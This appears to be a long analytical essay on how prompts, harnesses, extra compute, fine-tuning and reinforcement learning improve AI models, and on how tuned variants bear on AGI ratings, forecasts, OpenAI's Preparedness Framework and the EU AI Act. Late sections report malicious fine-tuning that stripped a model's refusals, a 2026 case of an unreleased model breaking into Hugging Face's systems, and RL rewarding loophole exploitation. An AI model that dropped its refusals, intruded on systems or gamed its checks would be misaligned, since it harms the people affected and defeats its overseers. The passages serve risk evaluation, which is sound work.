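The table lists the main ways to tune a model in order of depth, from changing the model's input to changing its weights. It uses the earlier notation, where $o_t$ is an observation, $\mu$ the rule that updates memory, $a_t$ an action and $\theta$ the weights.

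| Means | What goes in | What changes | Main cost | Effect outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and examples | Instructions, a few solved problems | $o_t$ | Longer inputs every time | Ends when someone removes the prompt |
| Tools and retrieval | A debugger, searchable documents | Available actions, and so $o_t$ | Building and running the tools | Helps wherever the tool is useful |
| Harness | Code for memory, checks and the order of steps | $\mu$ and $o_t$ | Engineers' time | Ranges from none to wide |
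| Extra computation | Longer reasoning or more attempts | The work behind each $a_t$ | The same bill on every task | Available for any task, with uneven gains |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Problems with correct answers | $\theta$ | Data and a training run | Stays in the weights, for better or worse |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with a way to score attempts | $\theta$ | Many attempts, plus training | Stays in the weights, for better or worse |

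### Training compute as a common unit

It is hard to compare the gains from these methods, because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a trivia quiz may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting every gain into training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. If a model trained with compute $C$ improves after tuning, and an untuned model would need compute $C'$ to match it, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

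$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One example is a program that checks solutions to maths problems. Training it on people's judgments of each step, not just on whether the final answer was right, raised accuracy by 8 points. Using about 200 times as much training compute raised accuracy on the same test by 20 points. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

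Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They took their data from other people's papers and ran no experiments, so they trust the overall pattern more than any single figure.

### Prompts and tools

Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding a few solved examples to the prompt had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but a smaller one on other benchmarks. This method needs no training, but the longer input means each answer takes at least five times as much compute. Asking a model to reason step by step had a CEG above 9 on many benchmarks and took about ten times as much compute to run.

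A prompt can't cause lasting forgetting, because the model is unchanged once the prompt is removed, but it can make a system worse while it is in use. If the flaw-finder is instructed to treat every function as a possible security hole, it will probably be slow and annoying to use for building a web page.

Tools can greatly improve small models. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Its fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training. The calculator only helped with arithmetic, but a debugger is more widely useful because it would help the coding agent with ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

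### When a harness helps and when it doesn't

A harness can get a perfect score without any intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves recorded from people. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a less obvious problem, a harness with strategies for the benchmark's games in general. Such a harness might do well on games its designers had never seen and still be useless for anything else.

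The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had targeted, so the gains seem to have carried over to one unfamiliar game but not the other. The foundation concludes that gains from specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but this looks more like unreliable transfer than no transfer.

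In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), each model wrote a complete harness, used it to play five development games and revised the code twice. Across 27 such series, results ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Scores improved more on the development games than on games held back for testing. Even a strong harness could lose abilities in a later revision, so forgetting can happen without any change to a model's weights.

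*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits from automatically improving the harness on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It also includes a comparison where the agent keeps refining its play with an unchanged harness, to separate these benefits from those of extra computation. This comparison gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after score, but it doesn't show that the improved harnesses would work on other kinds of task.

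A harness can also make a system worse at the task it was built for. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), an untrained version of Qwen, an openly available model, solved 31 of 100 held-out grid puzzles in a simple loop with no memory. In a more elaborate harness, it solved only 18 because it struggled to use the harness. Qwen also couldn't use the harness's notes and programs on new puzzles, even when a different model, GLM, had written them all while solving 98% of the earlier puzzles.

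*EnvHarness* (2026) reports better results for agents that learned skills in a simulated household and then used them on a type of chore left out of the learning. Skills from deliberately altered environments beat skills from the original ones on four of six chore types, by 3.1 points on average. They scored 16.4 points higher for cleaning objects but 8.7 points lower for heating them. These figures compare two ways of learning skills, so they don't show how much either improves on having none.

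### Paying for more thought

Extra computation can be used for longer reasoning, or for generating many attempts and choosing among them. In one experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the one it rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was above 26, but answering a question took about 200 times as much computation.

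The approach only works if the system can recognise a good answer, and the gains can run out quickly. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that train other models to improve them. Extra computation helped the agents on easier benchmarks, mostly early in a run. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths test, about 14 million additional tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy instead of finding a better one.

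Test-time training also uses extra computation, because the system trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, researchers at MIT used this method to make a fine-tuned model six times as accurate on ARC puzzles. When the system discards the new weights afterwards, it has to train again for the next puzzle, so the method is more like giving a model extra time to reason than like ordinary fine-tuning.

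### Fine-tuning, forgetting and transfer

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model problems with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The security team's data might be old programs with the vulnerable lines marked. The change remains after the task is over, so its effect on other tasks matters more than a prompt's does.

A model with two weights can show how training on one task affects another. Its output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 1. On an old task with the inputs (1, 1), it gives the correct answer, 2. Training it on a new task with the inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3 raises $w_1$ to 3 but leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the second input is 0. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

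This is forgetting, and it isn't inevitable. If the new task had been the inputs (1, −1) with the answer 2, training would have moved the weights to 2 and 0, and the old answer would still be correct. If the correct answer to the old task had been 4, the first round of training would have corrected the model's answer to a task it was never trained on, which is called transfer. Forgetting and transfer both happen because different tasks use the same weights.

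Large models have billions of weights, so nobody can predict the effect this way. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data or freeze most of the weights, but they still need to test the result on other tasks. For the flaw-finder, one such task is building web pages.

How much fine-tuning helps can depend on the test. Davidson and colleagues discuss Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM language model on scientific and mathematical text, at about 10% of the original training cost. On two difficult sets of problems, a Minerva model with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion. On two easier sets, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM. The fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 67-fold increase in model size on the difficult sets, but less than a 9-fold increase on the easier ones. InstructGPT, an early model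 trained to follow instructions, got much better at following them but did not improve on many standard language tests.

*Continual-ARC* is a clearer case of transfer. After training on expert guidance, Qwen solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 held-out puzzles. With guidance but no training, it solved between 22 and 33 in the same harness, and it had solved 31 in the simple loop. Some of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, but *Continual-ARC* concludes that the model also learned something about the puzzles themselves. The held-out puzzles came from the same library of 160 basic operations as the training puzzles, so this shows transfer to new combinations of familiar operations, not to a different kind of work.

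There is some disagreement about whether tuning adds abilities to a model or only brings out those it already has, which is called elicitation. The Interconnects article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* supports the elicitation view with the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers improved the later stages of training without changing most of pretraining. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that elicitation probably describes only light training that specialises a model, because leading developers now use so much computation in post-training.

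If training the flaw-finder only brought out abilities that the coding agent already had, another user might get the same results from the agent with a good enough prompt, but they couldn't if training added knowledge of vulnerabilities. A prompt that worked would show that training only elicited existing abilities. A long series of failed prompts wouldn't show that training added knowledge, since the next prompt might succeed.

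Training can't always replace a harness either. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which "student" models learned to imitate a model working inside a harness. Students of the same size never fully matched it, but larger students, longer reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The proposed explanation is that some problems, such as finding a route through a large maze, seem to need many steps in sequence. A harness can keep running until the search is finished, while a model that answers after a short chain of reasoning can't complete enough steps. The mathematical version of this explanation relies on an unproven assumption from complexity theory, but the experimental results don't.

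### Reinforcement learning on the task

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, but not a correct answer for each problem. The flaw-finder could try to break into a test program thousands of times, and training would make the actions in successful attempts more likely. The model has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. If the check has a loophole, training will reward exploiting it as much as it rewards real skill.

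This kind of training has made the 2023 cost figures look dated. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for reinforcement learning on its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. That training was for general reasoning rather than a single job. The book adds that by 2026 individual research experiments could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining used to account for 90% to 99% of training compute, but later stages can now use a significant amount. A small company adapting a model to its own documents may still pay very little.

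The best evidence of wide benefits comes from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares pairs of models with and without this training. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. Maths improved a lot, while creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken improved very little. Epoch AI warns that most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, which is where reasoning models do best. It's also hard to say how much of the improvement is transfer without knowing what the developers trained on.

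*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may be making some harnesses unnecessary. Developers increasingly train models inside a coding loop, where success depends on planning, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop. If models learn these habits, engineers don't have to supply them in code. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, but step-by-step reasoning is a precedent. It started as a way of prompting GPT-3, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* OpenAI eventually built it into o1.

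### Compute-equivalent gains since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training improved results on maths and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. Roughly half of the gain seems to come from the training itself and half from letting the model think for longer. This split relies on the assumption that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but can't confirm.

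*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports another estimate, in which Anthropic informally puts the improvement from all post-training enhancements at a factor of 3 per year. The paper multiplies this by growth of more than 10 times a year from larger and more efficient pretraining, for a total of more than 30 times a year. Multiplying the factors is reasonable if both kinds of improvement make models better at most tasks. It would be misleading for something like Toolformer's calculator, because a model that has become much better at arithmetic isn't equivalent overall to a much larger model.

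*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) emphasises that the size of the gain can also depend on the size of the model. Suppose an untuned model scores 20% with one unit of compute and gains 10 points each time compute increases tenfold, while a tuned model starts from the same 20% but gains 15. With 100 units, the untuned model scores 40% and the tuned model 50%. The untuned model would need 1,000 units to reach 50%, so the CEG is 10. With 10 units, the same calculation gives a CEG of about 3. The result at 100 units also depends on which model's score is the target. The tuned model could reach 40% with about 22 units, so for that target tuning reduces the compute needed by a factor of less than 5.

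Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) stops working as a measure when extra training compute barely improves performance. For Minerva combined with voting among many answers, a simple logarithmic formula gives a CEG of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues regard as implausible. They also say CEG is meaningless when tuning enables something no untuned model could do. For example, GPT-4 could synthesise chemicals when connected to laboratory equipment, but no amount of extra pretraining would have enabled it to do so without that equipment.

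This problem seems especially serious for 2026 agents. The harness studies mostly report scores and costs, which are harder to compare than a single multiplier but easier to interpret.

### The "tuned" o3

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 set a record on the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

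Training on the public training puzzles broke no rules. *ARC Prize 2025* describes them as a way to show the format and let systems learn the basic concepts. The label also doesn't prove that OpenAI made a special model for the test, since the puzzles could have been a tiny part of o3's general training. But someone who had practised on 300 similar puzzles would have an advantage over someone seeing the format for the first time.

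The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored much lower. The details in the table come from the post above and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% (low reasoning) and 53% (medium) |
| Training on ARC puzzles | 75% of the public training set | None directly, though some exposure is likely |
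| Model | The model tested in December | A different model |
| Computation | 6 or 1,024 attempts per puzzle | Less than the preview's maximum |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Product tuning | None reported | For chat and other products |

The gap between 53% and 75.7% doesn't measure the effect of training on the puzzles, because at least four other things also changed. Missing answers can't explain the whole gap. At medium reasoning, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong, but getting all seven right would have raised the score only to 60%. At the highest reasoning setting, o3 returned too few answers for a reliable score.

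The number of attempts probably isn't the main explanation either. The preview used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra 12 points came from making 171 times as many attempts, or about 1.6 points per doubling. If that trend held for fewer attempts, a single attempt would still have scored about 72%. That leaves the model, the length of its reasoning, the product tuning and the practice puzzles as possible causes. To isolate the effect of the practice puzzles, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them and test both versions with the same amount of computation.

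The preview's results also show why developers try to improve a model through training instead of running more attempts per puzzle. At the prices ARC Prize later used, each puzzle cost \$26 with 6 attempts and \$4,560 with 1,024. If a \$1 million training run had produced the same 12-point improvement, it would have paid for itself after about 220 puzzles.

### Astra's two scores

The o3 comparison changed almost everything at once. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come much closer to changing a single part of the system. The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model in two harnesses, though at different reasoning settings. ARC Prize also published results for each setting:

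| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,000 | \$18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
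| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |

In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long conversation. In the earlier notation, $\theta$ is the same in both harnesses, but $\mu$ is different. Astra did better with the adapter at every setting and always cost less. On games that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

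The harness effect is about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 80 points at low effort. Reasoning effort affects scores a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where there is little room left to improve. One likely reason it matters in the standard harness is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out much of the game again, and it can do this better if it thinks for longer. That doesn't explain why Astra scored higher there with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

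The adapter's features are for long conversations of any kind and contain nothing about the games, so they aren't tuned for ARC-AGI-3 in the way a harness full of game strategies would be. OpenAI had already reported that they tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They would probably also help a coding agent that has to remember why it rejected an idea two hours ago, though the game results don't measure how much. The results also weaken the idea that training has made harnesses unnecessary, because Astra was one of the strongest models available and still depended heavily on how its harness handled memory.

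ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also gives every company's model the same conditions. But people who take the test remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect testing a model with the adapter is closer to how people are tested.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. For some games it built small software libraries. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools. But Astra designed the maze tools itself while playing, without an engineer preparing them in advance. It therefore adapted its own system to the task, which is part of what the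 security team did for the flaw-finder.

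## Which level a tuned variant should get

Suppose a security team tunes a coding agent to find vulnerabilities, and the tuned variant does this as well as a leading expert while the original agent is mediocre at it. A framework could rate the original as mediocre at security based on its current performance, or as expert because the tuning showed that it can reach that level. Morris and colleagues want ratings to depend on a system's potential rather than its deployment, which favours "expert", but they also want benchmarks to approximate deployed rather than idealised performance, which favours "mediocre".

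### Four rules

There are at least four ways to settle this, and each answers a different question.

| Rule | What gets the level | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| As released | The base system as its developer supplies it | What can an ordinary customer expect today? |
| Best variant | The strongest version anyone has demonstrated | What have people already got this system to do? |
| Tuning budget | The strongest version someone could build with stated resources | What could a competitor or an attacker soon get it to do? |
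| Self-taught | The base system, plus any skills it acquired without human engineers | How far can the system extend its own abilities? |

The self-taught rule is only for deciding whether a system counts as an AGI. The others could apply to any capability level.

The as-released rule is the easiest to apply because anyone who can get the product can test it. But the level it assigns depends on how the product is packaged. If the coding agent's company put the flaw-finder behind the same chat window and routed security questions to it, the product's level in security would rise even though neither model had improved.

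The best-variant rule relies on demonstrated results rather than guesses, but the level then reflects how hard people have tried to adapt the model. A popular model that thousands of developers adapt will probably get a higher level than an equally capable model that few people use. The comparison with people also has to be fair. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people should have tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. If the flaw-finder gets a debugger, the human security experts should surely have one too.

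Under the tuning-budget rule, it doesn't matter whether anyone has tried the tuning yet. The budget has to cover money, engineers' time and data, and specify whether the engineers can change the model's weights. For example, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, asked whether an AI system would beat the combined predictions of users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. If no result settled this in time, the market's creator would estimate the probability that one engineer could have managed it in four months by fine-tuning an existing system and building a harness for it. This is an honest way to handle an untested budget, but it produces a probability rather than a level. A level would also need a date, because tuning methods improve and the same four months will probably achieve more next year.

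The self-taught rule tests the learning half of the working definition of AGI. Human engineers built the flaw-finder, so its skill doesn't count towards the coding agent's breadth. It would count if the coding agent had collected the old vulnerabilities, trained a copy of itself and checked the results.

One objection is that these two flaw-finders could have identical weights, so rating them differently because of their history conflicts with judging systems by what they can do. Crediting the coding agent for its ability to build flaw-finders reduces this problem. A tester could then ask the agent to build a specialist in an unfamiliar field, which is easier than finding out who did what in the original training.

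### Ten domains and five variants

In a hypothetical example, a base system performs at expert level in five of ten domains: programming, mathematics, law, accounting and translation. Engineers make five variants, each of which gains expert-level performance in one domain and loses it in another. The effects of real tuning are less regular.

| System | Gains | Loses | Expert domains |
|---|---|---|---|
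| Base system | – | – | 5 |
| Variant 1 | Medicine | Translation | 5 |
| Variant 2 | Chemistry | Law | 5 |
| Variant 3 | Teaching | Mathematics | 5 |
| Variant 4 | Negotiation | Accounting | 5 |
| Variant 5 | Music | Programming | 5 |

Together, the variants cover all ten domains, with one expert variant for each new domain and four for each old one. But no variant is an expert in more than five domains, so if "most cognitive domains" means at least six, none is broad enough to be AGI.

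Suppose each variant costs \$200,000 to make, and a router that sends each question to a suitable model costs \$50,000. The table shows how many expert domains would count under each rule.

| Rule | One model at a time | The collection |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 5 | 5, or 10 if the company sells the collection as one product |
| Best variant | 5 | 10 |
| Tuning budget of \$250,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Tuning budget of \$1,050,000 | 5 | 10 |
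| Self-taught | 5 | 5, or 10 if the base system made the variants and router itself |

The rules give different results here only when testers count the collection as one system. When testers rate one model at a time, the rules agree because every variant loses as much as it gains. The base system's owner can spend \$250,000 to add the medical variant, and the two models together cover six domains. It seems odd that adding a medical model and a switch could give a system enough breadth for AGI, though any threshold will have some system just below it.

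Counting domains also overstates what the collection can do, because real tasks often need several domains at once. The ten domains form 45 pairs, and for 30 of them at least one model is an expert in both domains. No model is an expert in any two of the new domains, such as medicine and chemistry. Of the 120 possible sets of three domains, only 40 have a model that covers all three.

If a task splits neatly into chemistry and medicine, the router can send each part to a different model. But a doctor might ask whether a patient's symptoms come from something at the factory where the patient works. That question may not split neatly, because answering it requires recognising which chemical facts matter medically.

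Hospitals face the same difficulty and still treat patients, so it isn't a reason to disqualify every collection of models. As with other workarounds, it seems best to count a collection if it works, meaning that a user can give it a goal without choosing a model and it does well on tasks that cross domains.

A separate entry seems clearest for a variant used on its own. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model's documentation should describe its mixture of performance levels. Developers could do the same for variants, for example by stating that the medical variant performs at expert level in medicine but no longer does in translation. A buyer would find that more useful than a single level for the whole family.

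### What counts as one system?

Metaculus is stricter about collections. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks Metaculus users to predict when a "single unified software system" will pass four tests that a typical university-educated person would find easy:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the program from a person
- Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret
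- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- the video game Montezuma's Revenge

To count as unified, the system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

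Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* and Manifold's market of the same name use the same criteria, which require a single unified system and set harder tests that only some people need to be able to pass. The tests include a two-hour conversation in which judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine.

One objection from a forum debate is that a system can be unified without being general. Someone could fine-tune GPT-5 on exam problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would use the same weights for all these tasks, so it wouldn't be a set of sub-systems, and it could easily produce an explanation of its reasoning, accurate or not. But it might be no better at other tasks, and could even be worse.

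A defender of the questions replied that the tests are so different that a single system that passed them without being trained only for them would be general enough to do many other things. The critic answered that the wording doesn't forbid training a system only for the tests. The defender agreed but pointed out that nobody seemed to be doing this, though it looked possible.

The critic is mostly right. The weaker question limits exam practice to fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, but it allows training on other mathematics problems. The fact that nobody has tried isn't very reassuring, because publicity could be reason enough to try, and OpenAI did train o3 on most of the public ARC puzzles before its record score. Adding a fifth test, chosen after the developer has submitted the system, would be a simple improvement.

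The requirement can also exclude systems that are general. The ten-domain collection would probably fail because it consists of specialists joined by a router, even if those specialists worked together perfectly, while GPT-5 tuned for four tests could pass. If the aim is to find out when AI becomes general, these results should be reversed.

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related concern, that a rigid model could meet the harder criteria without being able to create new capabilities for itself. The market gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak, but it had very few traders and depends on its creator's judgement. A self-taught rule would address this concern directly.

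### The case for specialists

Some researchers would welcome a collection of specialized systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some develop new services. Together they could provide very general abilities without any single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them.

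On this view, it may be a mistake to look for a single model that crosses the AGI threshold. The rating would still depend on how far the development of new services is automated. If human engineers do most of it, the collection's new skills don't count under the self-taught rule, but if it is automated, the collection can learn as a whole even when none of its members can.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that the field should abandon generality as a goal. They think even people aren't general. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their blind spots.

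Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Their reply seems right, but it matters little for a capability scale whose tasks come from human work, because people can handle nearly all of those tasks.

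"Superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) is a proposed alternative to AGI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. The proposed measure of SAI is how quickly it acquires new skills.

Their case for specialisation relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore do well only by suiting the problems it faces. They add that tasks can compete for a model's capacity, so that training on one harms another. AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures because it was designed for that, and they doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would match it. For important work such as medicine, they would build the best possible specialists and, where necessary, a system to coordinate them.

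The theorem is a weak argument against general systems because it also covers problems with no pattern, while the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They also point out that some models that seem general route each query through specialised parts of their weights. Such a model is in some sense a collection of specialists, but people would still rate it as one system.

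SAI is also a demanding standard. It covers every task people can do, including physical ones, which is much broader than "most cognitive domains". Since it measures how fast an agent learns, five variants built by engineers wouldn't show that the base system in the example is adaptable. But Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify how much help from engineers is allowed or how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

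Whether the specialists form one system matters to Aguirre because he thinks the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence would let companies replace people wholesale. If people have to coordinate the specialists, those people still have jobs. A collection that coordinated itself could have all three properties, even if each member was narrow.

### Tuned variants in safety tests

AI developers also have to consider variants when they decide on precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The 2025 version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. If a few weeks of tuning could take a model past the High threshold, developers who tested only the released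 version would miss the need for those safeguards.

Tuned variants matter especially for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain these models and the developer can't take them back. OpenAI therefore made deliberately dangerous versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes two kinds of "malicious fine-tuning". In one, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and found that this needn't reduce its abilities. In the other, they tried to maximise its skill in a particular domain by using specialised data, a better harness, repeated attempts at each question, and training in the use of tools such as a web browser.

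Overall, the tuned models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The researchers also compared them with other companies' open-weight models to estimate how much risk a release would add. That comparison is relevant to whether to release a model, but it shouldn't affect the model's level, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as capable if a competitor's model can do the same.

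METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That limit is close to a tuning-budget rule with a fairly small budget. A government with a year to spend and its own biologists might get much further, so the study is better evidence about attackers with modest resources than about well-resourced ones.

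Failed attempts at tuning, like failed prompts, can't prove that a model lacks an ability, and a popular model will have far more users than it had testers. Developers can compensate by giving evaluators advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version that never refuses or permission to fine-tune the model. But in early 2025, a researcher who had helped start this kind of testing still complained that task-specific fine-tuning wasn't the norm.

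A rule that assigns levels to systems as released also fails when a model is dangerous before release. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was unreleased, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so it would have had no level under the as-released rule. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes evaluations at three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and wider release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

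### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has duties such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, but the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

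If the original model took $6 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), the limit is a third of that, or $2 \times 10^{25}$. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed limit instead, which is a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. If the model in this example has systemic risk, the fixed limit is six times lower. A company that used $10^{25}$ FLOP to modify it would then become a provider only if it had to use the fixed limit.

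The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third figure, which the Commission expects modifiers to exceed only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The security team would almost certainly stay far below the limit, since fine-tuning has typically taken a tiny fraction of the original compute. The team's debugger and harness don't involve any training, so they wouldn't count towards the limit, however much they improved the flaw-finder. The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but a small company can estimate compute before starting work, which is much harder to do for a change in capability.

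The Commission also considers who does the tuning. It treats everything a provider does after the start of pretraining as part of one model's life cycle, so if the coding agent's own company had trained the flaw-finder, the Commission would count the two as the same model regardless of how much compute the company used. This rule makes sense for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't work for a capability scale, because the flaw-finder is equally good at finding flaws whoever trained it.

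The guidelines also consider breadth. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP just to transcribe speech isn't a general-purpose model, even though it exceeds the $10^{23}$ FLOP that usually indicates one. By the same reasoning, heavy tuning could make a general-purpose model too narrow to count as one. But if the original had systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the one-third limit, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too. This default seems sensible, because a variant that had lost nine of its ten domains could still be very dangerous in the tenth.

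## How definitions change forecasts and verdicts

Median forecasts for AGI, or for something close to it, range from 2028 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress, but they are also answering different questions. In September 2026, people similarly disagreed about whether the same model meant AGI had arrived.

### Five thresholds and their dates

The table compares forecasts from three sources. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of AGI questions in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two rows come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

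| Threshold | What has to happen | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests that a typical university-educated person would find easy | About 1,800 Metaculus users | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | About 1,900 Metaculus users | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI experts | 2050, if before 2100 |
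| The same | The same | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
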